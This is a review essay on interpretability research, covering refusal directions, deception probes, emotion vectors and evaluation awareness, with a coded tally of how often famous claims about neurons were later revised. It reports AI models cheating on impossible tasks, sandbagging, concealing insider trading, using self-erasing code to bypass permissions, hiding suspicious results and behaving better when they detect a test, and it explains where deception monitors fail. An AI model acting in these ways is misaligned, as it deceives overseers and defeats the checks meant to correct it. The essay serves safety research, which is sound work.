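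A dictionary can be useful in this way without being unique. One base64 feature and three narrower ones can both describe the same model correctly at different levels of detail, and the narrower ones revealed a distinction the researchers hadn't expected. A feature that appears in only one training run can still suggest a hypothesis for researchers to test with new text and by changing the model's activations.

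Gaps and unstable features matter more for monitoring a model than for learning what it represents. A feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short" would still show that the model tracks first letters, but a filter that relied on it would miss "short" every time.

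## Directions used to judge the safety of models, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 researchers have reported directions for refusal, deception, emotions and awareness of being tested. Developers now use some of them in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Mislabelling one of these directions matters more than mislabelling a butterfly detector, because it could lead a developer to release a model that deceives its users, or to trust good behaviour that appears only in tests.

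### A single direction for refusal

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 openly available chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found that, in each model, changing the activations along a single direction in the residual stream changed whether the model declined a request. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, cite this as a good example of causal evidence, because refusals changed as predicted while scores on general tests stayed close to normal.

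One exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports that repeating the intervention on a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters lowered its TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8. The direction therefore affects something besides refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues' main finding was that more than one direction can control refusal. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that each controlled it, and so did mixtures of them with no negative weights. Such mixtures form a cone. For example, the cone formed by (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). The more directions a cone had, the more of its mixtures controlled refusal poorly, though larger models seemed to support larger cones.

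A cone contains infinitely many directions, but they could all act through one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that changing the activations along one direction altered how strongly another appeared in later layers, even when the two were perpendicular. They then searched for directions that do not affect each other in any layer, and found several that influenced refusal more than random directions did, although each further direction had a weaker effect. Changing several at once had a larger effect than changing one, which is evidence for more than one mechanism.

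The search selected directions by whether they change the model's answers, so it could have found pathways that are inactive in normal use, as Makelov and colleagues warned. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that text alone can alter the activity along one of the independent directions. But they found that text by searching for it, so their result doesn't show that the model uses the direction when it handles ordinary requests.

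### Harmfulness and the decision to refuse

A direction that controls refusal might represent how harmful a request is, or only the decision to decline it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) distinguished these by examining harmless requests that models refused and harmful requests that they answered. At the last token of the request, the activations resembled those for other requests that were equally harmful, but at the end of the prompt, after the formatting that follows the request, they resembled those for requests that had received the same response.

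The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction at the first of these positions and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. Adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish them. So they followed each request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

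The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing. If that direction only made the model more likely to decline, it should have strengthened "No". The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" was already the right answer and a general push towards declining would also favour it.

Some jailbreaks weaken a model's refusal signal but leave much of its harmfulness signal in place, so a monitor that reads the harmfulness signal can still detect the request. On requests that used persuasion to get past a Qwen2 model, a classifier based on this signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

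### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are harmless but incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 groups of prompts, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person. In a Gemma 2 model, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety-related prompts resembled one another more than they resembled those for incomplete or impossible requests.

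Steering with any of these directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. The test used 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unaltered model refused half of each group. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on harmful prompts and 93% on benign ones. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. One made it stress that it isn't human, and another made it respond with short expressions of confusion.

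Directions can differ this much and still act alike if they share a component. The directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and adding either one to a model's activations raises the first number by the same amount. If the first number determines whether the model refuses and the others determine the wording, both directions will make the model refuse, but in different words. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern with sparse autoencoders, with a small core of features shared by many kinds of refusal and a longer list specific to one or a few kinds.

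The steering result is less striking than it looks, because any direction that makes a model refuse nearly everything produces the same scores. At lower strengths, most of the directions for non-safety refusals took effect somewhat more gradually. In a Qwen model, the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect even at the reported strength, and the model refused 50% of harmful and 47% of benign prompts. Suppressing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety groups.

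The 2024 claim that one direction can change how often a model refuses has held up well in later teams' work. The claim that refusal has only one direction has been overturned, and the original direction is a poor measure of how harmful a request is. Joad and colleagues studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the structure of refusal may differ in much larger models.

### A probe for deception

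Anyone can see a refusal in a model's output, but successful deception is hard to see, so an internal detector would be more useful and is also harder to check. Many recent studies start from a probe by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), described in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain how it works:

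1. The researchers give the model the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", or the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest".
2. They insert the same factual statement after both instructions as if the model had written it, for example one about the blue whale.
3. They train a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction came first. They leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so that the probe can't rely on whether the finished sentence is true.

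Researchers tested a probe on scenarios in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The probe achieved an AUC above 0.96.

Bao and colleagues used AUC ("area under the curve", also called AUROC) for truth probes. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. If three deceptive responses score 9, 6 and 4, and three honest ones score 7, 3 and 2, the deceptive response scores higher in 7 of the 9 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Guessing would give 0.5.

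A monitor needs a threshold, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee that a good one exists. Suppose 2% of honest responses score higher than every deceptive response, and the other 98% score lower. The AUC is 0.98, but a threshold that flags only 1% of honest responses misses every deceptive one.

*AgentDecept* (2026) reports a milder case. A probe for falsified work by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979. With the threshold set for false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, and a detector caught 57% of those while flagging 2% of the others, about 97% of its alarms would be false. The probe also read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations while that model processed transcripts written by Gemini. Its score shows that GLM's activations distinguish deceptive transcripts from others,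 but the probe can't detect anything that Gemini represented without writing it down.

### Honest text that sets off the alarm

Gupta and colleagues tested two of the 2025 probes, one trained on pairs of instructions and one on role-playing scenarios. They wrote prompts that call for the model to produce false or deceptive sentences without trying to mislead anyone. For example, the model had to be sarcastic, give "wrong answers only", speak as an alien or a medieval peasant, or recite or translate a deceptive line. The probes often raised false alarms on these prompts.

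The results count against the claim that the probes detect an intention to deceive. The probes may still detect false statements, since a probe for those could reasonably respond to many of these texts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had acknowledged that their probes can respond to the topic of deception.

Natarajan and colleagues examined whether better training could produce one probe for all kinds of deception. Across 2,000 probes on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC, far more than the layer or the choice of facts. The original wording gave an average AUC of 0.689 over ten datasets, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Using the best probe for each dataset, from a set designed around types of deception such as concealment or lying under pressure, raised the average to 0.797.

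The gain of 0.108 is biased upward, because each dataset's best probe was chosen by its score on that same dataset. With 23 instruction pairs to choose from, luck alone would raise the average somewhat. The paper's experiments on artificial data suggest that matching can also work when the type of deception is known beforehand.

The largest gain came on a dataset of lies under pressure about facts the model knows, where AUC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. A score of 0.374 means the original probe usually ranked honest responses as more deceptive than the lies. Reversing its output would have given 0.626, so most of the improvement comes from correcting the order. However, reversing a probe's output to fix this failure requires knowing in advance that it will occur.

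### Finding the part that transfers

Deception probes, like truth probes, can miss information that the activations contain. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-playing scenarios in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on other kinds of deception. They broke the activations down into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They then selected a small set of components one at a time, each time adding the one that most improved the AUC on the new kind of deception.

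| New kind of deception | All activations | Components chosen with labelled examples of it | 19 components chosen by description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report that conceals insider trading | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

On average, 8 to 15 components were enough, depending on the dataset. On a third dataset, where a model was asked to confirm what it had done, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

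The probe's weights still came only from the role-playing scenarios, so a direction learned there can transfer to other deception. But finding the right components required labelled examples of the deception to be detected, and a developer won't have those for a kind nobody has seen. The method in the last column of the table needs no such examples. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component from its highest- and lowest-scoring texts, and kept the 19 that seemed most likely to generalise. This recovered most of the loss on insider trading but only a quarter of the loss on deliberate underperformance. They didn't change the components in the model, so the components' causal role is untested.

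### Deception with and without instructions

Researchers often train deception probes on models that they have told to lie, because this makes labelling easy. A deployed model may deceive its users without being told to. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared the directions for instructed and uninstructed deception in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using scenarios with an incentive to deceive to produce the uninstructed kind. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.01 expected by chance, so they share a component but are far from identical.

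A probe trained on uninstructed deception classified 98% of instructed cases correctly, while probes trained on instructed deception classified at most 89% of uninstructed cases correctly. The probes trained on instructed deception were much worse at identifying the type of deception, recognising only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of omissions. A probe developed on instructed deception, which is easy to label, may therefore be weakest on uninstructed deception, which matters most.

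Subtracting a deception direction also made the model more honest. Among uninstructed responses that had contained fabrication, subtracting the instructed direction made 96.6% honest and subtracting the uninstructed one made 86.2% honest, well above the 35% average for random directions. However, these percentages are consistent with 28 and 25 out of only 29 scenarios. The baseline is also surprisingly high, possibly because Luikham chose scenarios in which the model had already fabricated something once. If the model's answers vary between attempts, some would have become honest without steering.

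The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for uninstructed deception had a balanced accuracy of 53%, barely better than guessing. The best probes used the tokens of the response. A direction that controls deception well may therefore be nearly useless for detecting it. Conversely, some accurate truth probes had weak effects when researchers steered with them.

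Larger datasets and more complex probes have produced better detectors. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes that combine several layers and many tokens on about 163,000 transcripts. In one test, two models denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had. A probe distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUC of 0.995. The transcripts had the same structure, so differences in wording can't easily explain this result, but the models were trained separately and may differ in other ways. Hollinsworth and colleagues claim to detect statements that a model represents as false, and explicitly not an intention to deceive, which makes their claim easier to test.

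### Emotion vectors

In 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported directions for 171 human emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, each derived from stories the model wrote about that emotion. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) summarises the findings. The directions are arranged roughly by how pleasant and how intense the emotions are, as in psychologists' models of human emotion. They respond to whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, including a fictional character's, so they don't measure a lasting mood.

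Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model on coding tasks with no legitimate solution. Adding the "desperation" direction raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%, while adding "calm" reduced it to zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview extended the method to a more capable model. On tasks the model kept failing, the desperation signal rose, then fell once the model found a way forward, even by cheating. However, steering with directions for pleasant emotions made destructive actions more frequent, and steering with those for unpleasant emotions made them rarer.

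Peiris proposes that the model represents its situation, for example how few options remain or whether anyone is watching, and that emotion vectors are a projection of this representation that captures only the part people describe in emotional language. Suppose the model stores two numbers, one for how few options remain and one for how closely others are watching, and the desperation vector measures only the first. The situations (3, 0) and (3, 4) then both get a desperation score of 3, although the model may hide its actions only in the second situation. Steering with the vector would still change behaviour, because it changes the first number.

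Both readings predict most of the published results, so a comparison with random directions can't distinguish them. A vector that clearly outperforms random ones could still have the wrong name. The experiments on destructive actions included a more informative comparison, using a direction for a "perfectionist" persona, which is a character trait rather than an emotion. This direction made the model more cautious, as directions for unpleasant emotions did, which suggests that caution may be a better name for what these directions share.

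Peiris's other arguments are weaker. In one episode, the signals for hope and satisfaction rose while the model gave a false proof of something unprovable. Peiris finds this odd for a functional emotion, since the model had achieved nothing, but people are also pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong. Peiris also notes that steering with desperation increased cheating without making the model's writing sound desperate, but a cause of cheating needn't affect tone. The term "situation" is also so broad that it could fit almost any result unless researchers specify beforehand which features of the situation matter.

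The proposal can be tested on two other episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. In one, it used self-erasing code to get around its permissions, and in the other, it widened a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic analysed both with autoencoder features, including some for concealment and strategic manipulation. If the emotion vectors stay flat in these episodes, a monitor for desperation would miss this kind of behaviour.

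### What an average can hide

Researchers usually report the effect of steering as an average over many prompts. Suppose that adding a "calm" direction lowers the probability of cheating by 0.4 on six tasks and raises it by 0.2 on four others. The average falls by 0.16, so the steering appears to work even though the model is now more likely to cheat on four of the ten tasks.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* reports that, on a set of questions about gun rights, the average effect of a steering vector rose smoothly with its strength, but a significant fraction of the individual examples moved the wrong way. It also describes an autoencoder feature that seemed important for completing sentences about two people. Closer inspection showed that the feature was involved only when the names came in one order.

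An average effect can conceal opposite effects on individual tasks, to an extent that depends on the starting rate. If a model cheats in 5% of attempts and steering raises this to 70%, the probability of cheating must have risen on at least 65% of the tasks, because it can't rise by more than 100 points on any one task. A change from 50% to 60% is much less informative, because 30% of the tasks could have switched to cheating while 20% switched away from it. Reporting the spread of individual effects along with the average would distinguish these mixed changes from uniform ones. It would also help to know what the tasks with opposite effects share, because they may be much more common in deployment than in the test.

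### Awareness of being tested

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes experiments that inhibit the model's internal representations of being evaluated and then repeat tests for misaligned behaviour, deception and flattery. If the model behaves worse with these representations inhibited, its good behaviour may have depended on detecting the test. Such experiments need a control that inhibits random directions instead.

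The newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026), reports how often awareness of being tested seems to affect the model's choices. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviews the transcript of each behavioural audit, and a judge then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The judge gave at least 6 to 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

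The figure depends on the tools' labels, on the investigator's reading of them and on the judge. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gives separate behavioural evidence from an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1 the rates were 57% and 53%. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the result bears on both.

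The experiment changes only the prompt, so it doesn't depend on assumptions about what a direction represents. It covers a single environment and an unusually obvious hint, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The sentence may also have served as a reminder to follow the rules. Still, anyone who had tested Fable 5.2 in that environment only with the sentence included would have underestimated its rate of cheating without the sentence by a factor of about five.

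### What system cards base on directions

Anthropic's cards from 2026 use internal evidence mainly to explain a model's behaviour, and behavioural evidence to rate its safety.

| Conclusion | Main evidence | Separate behavioural evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview shows signs of desperation before it cheats | Emotion vectors | For the cheating, but not for the desperation |
| Mythos 5 is about as well aligned as Opus 4.8 | Tests of behaviour | The conclusion is itself about behaviour |
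| Mythos 5 is aware that some of its destructive actions are transgressive | Interpretability analyses | For the actions, but not for the awareness |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low", no longer "very low" | Incidents in cybersecurity evaluations | The incidents are behaviour |
| Awareness of a test shapes a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2 audits | Internal readouts | Less cheating by Fable 5.2 in one environment when the prompt mentions a benchmark |

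Both conclusions about Mythos 5 come from the summary of its June card, in which Anthropic distinguishes behavioural tests from interpretability. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the higher risk rating to greater uncertainty after the incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, keeps the rating at "low".

The risk rating would not need to change even if every emotion vector were misnamed. The claim that Mythos 5 is aware of its transgressions is more vulnerable to revision. It also matters in practice, because a model that breaks a rule by mistake needs a different remedy from one that represents the rule and breaks it anyway. Gupta and colleagues' standard requires interventions and tests of other explanations for any claim about why a model acts as it does. One test here might check whether the same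 internal signals appear when the model only describes someone else's wrongdoing, since the deception probes responded to recited lies.

The behavioural evidence is not fully independent of the internal evidence either. Behavioural tests support a safety rating only if the model would act the same way outside them. The more often a model recognises a test and adjusts its behaviour, the weaker the evidence from a good result. To estimate how often that happens, researchers need either internal readouts or experiments like peralice's.

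## How many of the claims were revised

No published study appears to have drawn a random sample of claims about neurons or directions and measured how many were later revised. The closest is a pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, who collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and recorded whether anyone had replicated each one. However, the findings they highlight are about how the claims were worded, and the replication tables are disabled in their analysis script. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, a website, grades well-known findings by the strength of the evidence for them, but these grades don't measure how often claims were revised.

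The following table is a new coding of 18 well-known cases, not a published result. It is based on the strongest claim the discoverers made about each unit and the test that did most to settle that claim. A claim counts as narrowed if only a milder version of the same kind of claim held up. It counts as overturned if that kind of claim failed, even if a more modest kind still holds for the same unit. Tests in the discovery paper don't count, but follow-ups on new models or data do, even if some of the same researchers took part.

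| Case | Strongest claim originally made | Decisive test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat neuron (2011) | Detector: separates cats from other pictures | Full range: about 74% accuracy, against 65% for always answering "no" | Narrowed |
| Object detectors (2014–2017) | Detector: single units detect objects | Full range: no hidden unit in the classifiers tested separated a class from everything else | Narrowed |
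| Quotation and line-length cells (2015) | Detector: track quotations and position in the line | None | Untested |
| Sentiment neuron (2017) | Exclusive: holds nearly all the information about sentiment | Search elsewhere: the other 4,095 units together did better | Overturned |
| Number units (2019) | Causal: very few cells carry grammatical number over a distance | Ablation in 20 more models | Upheld |
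| Curve detectors (2020) | Exclusive: ten neurons cover every orientation and have no important second function | Search elsewhere: combinations of neurons carry the missing orientations | Narrowed |
| CLIP multimodal neurons (2021) | Causal: a finance neuron makes a classifier see a piggy bank | None | Untested |
| Knowledge neurons (2021) | Causal: a few neurons store a fact | Ablation: the model usually still gives the right answer | Narrowed |
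| Unsupervised truth direction (2022) | Detector: consistency picks out what the model knows | New data: the probes learned irrelevant words and opinions | Overturned |
| Othello board (2022) | Causal: the model stores and uses the board, but not linearly | New labels: linear probes read the board | Narrowed |
| Sentiment direction (2023) | Causal: the model uses it to judge sentiment | Ablation and steering of a related direction in newer models | Upheld |
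| GPT-4's neuron explanations (2023) | Top-response: the best ones account for most of a neuron's strongest activity | Full range: poor detectors, which nobody had claimed they weren't | Upheld |
| French neuron (2023) | Causal: responds to French and helps to predict it | None | Untested |
| Supervised truth direction (2023) | Causal: stands for truth and controls how the model labels statements | New data: unreliable on harder statements and in some layers | Narrowed |
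| Claude 3 Sonnet features (2024) | Causal: steering has the effect the label predicts | None | Untested |
| Refusal direction (2024) | Exclusive: refusal depends on a single direction | Search elsewhere: several directions control it | Overturned |
| Deception direction (2025) | Detector: recognises strategic deception | New data: false alarms on sarcasm, role play and recitation | Narrowed |
| Emotion vectors (2026) | Causal: adding "desperation" makes the model cheat | None | Untested |

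Later research upheld three of the 18 claims, narrowed seven and overturned three. The other five remain untested. The 10 revised claims make up 56% of the total and 77% of the 13 that anyone tested. In the Othello case, the revision strengthened the evidence for a direction.

### Totals by claim and by test

| Strongest claim | Upheld | Narrowed | Overturned | Untested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
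| Top-response | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Detector | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Causal | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Exclusive | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 18 |

None of the detector or exclusive claims survived a test as originally stated. Exclusive claims are the easiest to refute, because finding one other unit that does the same job is enough. No causal claim has been overturned, but nobody has retested four of the nine.

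| Decisive test | Upheld | Narrowed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full range of activations | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Ablation or steering | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| New data or new labels | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Search elsewhere in the same model | 0 | 1 | 2 |

New data and searches elsewhere in the model led to a revision in all seven cases, and the other tests did so in three of six. This doesn't mean that new data is a harsher test than ablation, because researchers choose a test to suit the claim. For example, a search of the rest of the model can refute only a claim that a particular neuron or direction is the only one of its kind.

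Replication alone did not decide any of the 18 cases. When researchers looked for a cat neuron or a sentiment neuron in another training run, they found one. The original measurements were mostly repeatable, and problems with the claims appeared when someone measured something the first study had left out. Comparisons with random directions didn't decide any of these cases either, but they did settle the broader question of whether neurons in image networks align with concepts better than random directions do.

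### How uncertain the count is

If the 18 cases were a random sample, a 95% Wilson interval would show which underlying revision rates are compatible with the count. For a share *p* of *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96, it runs between

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Ten of the 18 claims were revised, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 34% to 75%. For the 13 claims that were tested, the interval is 50% to 92%. Even if the 18 claims were a random sample, the share of claims in the field that need revision could plausibly be as low as a third or as high as three-quarters. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but the truth and deception probes failed on new data for similar reasons.

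The coding also adds uncertainty. A more lenient coder could remove three revisions. The curve neurons do respond to curves as described, and their gaps in coverage are small. "A single direction" for refusal could mean that one direction is enough to control it, which is true. The Othello result might not belong among the failures. A stricter coder could add two revisions. GPT-4's explanations would count as narrowed if they were read as descriptions of what a neuron detects. The features of Claude 3 Sonnet would count as narrowed if they were read as the model's basic units, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, later work found that features from one size of autoencoder break down into features from another.

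The number of revisions could therefore be from 7 to 12. The interval for 7 starts at 20%, and the interval for 12 ends at 84%. Two of the three "upheld" verdicts are also uncertain, because four of the researchers who reported the number units also worked on the follow-up, and the later study of sentiment tested a related direction rather than the original one. If both were counted as untested, 10 of the 11 tested claims would have been revised.

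### Which claims get tested

The 18 cases are famous, and famous claims attract critics, who prefer to test claims they expect to find flawed. Suppose that 30 of 100 claims are flawed, and that critics test 12 of the flawed claims and 3 of the sound ones. The published tests would show a failure rate of 80%, when the true rate is 30%. Researchers who repeat an experiment and find nothing wrong also have less reason to publish, which raises the published rate further.

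On the other hand, famous claims may be better supported than obscure ones. Most labels for neurons and features are never rechecked. GPT-2 XL's neurons alone have 307,200 automatic explanations, most of which scored poorly from the start, so a random sample of all labels could easily have a higher failure rate than the famous cases.

Zephaniah Roe, who was raising money for a team to replicate AI safety papers, discussed both problems in *Principles for meta science and AI safety replications* (2026). Roe compared looking for bad papers to looking for haunted houses, because a team told to find them will find some whether or not they exist. Roe thinks influential papers are rarely simply wrong, and that more often their results "don't tell the full story". The 18 cases fit that description fairly well, since seven claims were narrowed and three were overturned. When a reader suggested that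 important results attract scrutiny anyway, Roe replied that many important papers aren't quite famous enough to attract it.

Researchers have also revised a larger share of the older claims. Of the ten first made before 2023, they have revised seven and left two untested. Of the eight made since, they have revised three and left three untested. Newer claims may be more careful, or critics may not have examined them yet, but there are too few claims to tell which.

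As Shi and colleagues note, outsiders also have little means of repeating studies of proprietary models, such as those of the Claude 3 Sonnet features and the emotion vectors. Lack of access can't explain every gap in replication, since CLIP and the Pythia model with the French neuron are openly available.

Interpretability has no equivalent of two psychology projects that dealt with selection bias by choosing a sample of studies before repeating any of them. Transparent Replications picks recent papers at random from top journals and had completed a dozen replication attempts when it first reviewed its results. An earlier project, discussed in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence* (2026), set out to repeat 100 findings from leading psychology journals.

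### A comparison with clinical research

The best-known count in medicine is a closer parallel because it also covers famous claims. *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (2005), by John Ioannidis, examined 49 clinical studies published in major journals between 1990 and 2003 and cited more than 1,000 times each. Of these, 45 had reported that a treatment or preventive measure worked. Ioannidis compared each with later studies that were at least as large or better controlled, and sorted the results into four outcomes that roughly match those used for the 18 cases.

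| Outcome | Clinical studies | Claims about units |
|---|---|---|
| Replicated, or upheld | 20 (44%) | 3 (17%) |
| Later effect weaker, or claim narrowed | 7 (16%) | 7 (39%) |
| Contradicted, or overturned | 7 (16%) | 3 (17%) |
| Unchallenged, or untested | 11 (24%) | 5 (28%) |
| Total | 45 | 18 |

Among tested claims, the revision rate was 41% in medicine (14 of 34) and 77% for neurons and directions. Narrowed claims account for nearly all of the difference, which may reflect how the two fields state their claims more than how reliable they are. A clinical trial specifies a treatment, a group of patients and an outcome such as heart attacks, so a later trial can measure the same effect again and find it smaller. The claim "this neuron detects cats" doesn't specify an error rate, a set of pictures or a threshold. Critics have to choose these themselves, and they can nearly always find a choice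 that makes the claim look too strong.

The clinical count is also better designed. Ioannidis selected studies using a citation threshold, so his opinion of them could not affect which were included. He also compared them with less-cited studies from the same journals and found no significant difference in the share refuted, so being highly cited didn't seem to explain why results failed.

Study design seemed to matter. Later research contradicted or weakened five of the six studies that had not assigned patients to treatments at random, but only nine of the 39 randomised trials. Interpretability has a similar divide between observing a unit and intervening on it. Later work revised four of the five tested claims about top responses and detection, and three of the five tested causal claims. The causal claims held up more often, as the randomised trials did, but a different outcome in a single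 case could erase the gap.

### Wording and unstated assumptions

If researchers routinely word claims more strongly than their evidence allows, critics can narrow many of those claims without faulting any experiment. Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how common such overstatement is. They ranked the method and wording of each claim on a three-step scale. A probe reaches the first step, which is showing an association, and ablation reaches the second, which is showing the effect of an intervention. Words such as "encodes", "stores" or "*the* circuit" belong on the third step because they imply that the mechanism is necessary or the only one.

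The wording was at least one step stronger than the method supported for 99 of 185 claims (53.5%, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%). The gap was two steps for 12.4% of claims, typically because researchers had trained a probe and then written that the model "encodes" something. Papers on circuits (groups of components that together perform a task) had the highest average rate, at 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, at 35%.

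These figures depend heavily on how the claims were coded. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding with human oversight, and when the same model classified the same claims from a single fixed prompt, the rate fell to 41.9%. Excluding 12 claims whose wording may only be convention lowers the main rate to 47.0%. Joshi and colleagues didn't choose the papers at random, and they warn against treating the rate as evidence that the findings are unreliable. Several groups had replicated the results of one paper with very strong wording.

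Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for identification assumptions, which are conditions that must hold before a measured effect counts as evidence for a particular cause. For example, a successful swap along a direction shows how a model normally works only if the swap doesn't activate a usually silent pathway. Economists commonly state such assumptions so that others can challenge them.

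Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers, including those on Claude 3 Sonnet's features and on GPT-4's explanations of neurons. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five papers used a score, such as one for how interpretable the features are, to support a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did so partially. The other two were about how such scores can mislead.

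Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again found no such section in any of them. That adds little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section of the main text wouldn't appear. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how the coders' disagreements are settled. The coders agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, at 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some details are also unreliable. For example, Lin and Liu attribute the features in *Towards Monosemanticity* to GPT-2, when they came from a one-layer transformer. The result for the first ten papers is still informative, but it mainly shows that there is no convention of including such a section, since a paper can test an assumption without giving it a heading.

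### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signal seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The scanner measured so many spots that some matched by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same weakness and a deeper one. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. They then looked for correlations between sentiment and the main directions of variation in each layer. At the usual significance cut-off, about one comparison in 20 should pass by luck, and several did. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

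Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the correlations that arose by chance. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network still passes on information about which words it received. The proposed remedy is to run every analysis on randomised networks too, and report how far the trained network's results exceed theirs. For probes, this eliminated some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

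A more serious weakness of random baselines is that they can't distinguish between incompatible explanations that fit a real effect equally well. For example, many directions inside a refusal cone control refusal, and no baseline identifies one of them as *the* refusal direction. More targeted interventions might identify one by revealing conditions under which the candidates behave differently.

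*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how often analyses of circuits disagree. It compared thousands of defensible ways of analysing the same model on the same task, and sorted the conclusions into nine kinds by the circuit's location and size. Two analyses picked at random reached different conclusions 73% of the time. Some of these disagreements were only about size, but 48% of the analyses placed the circuit in early layers and 44% in late ones, so more than half of all pairs disagreed about location. The result may not carry over to single units, which leave an analyst fewer choices, but it shows that two teams can contradict each other without either making a mistake. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting accounts of one mechanism, and a third study later found both partly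 right.

### Running the studies again

AI agents now make it easy to rerun a study's code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks whether interpretability research is consistent and reproducible, and whether its findings generalize. Of the 30 projects they checked, more than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure.

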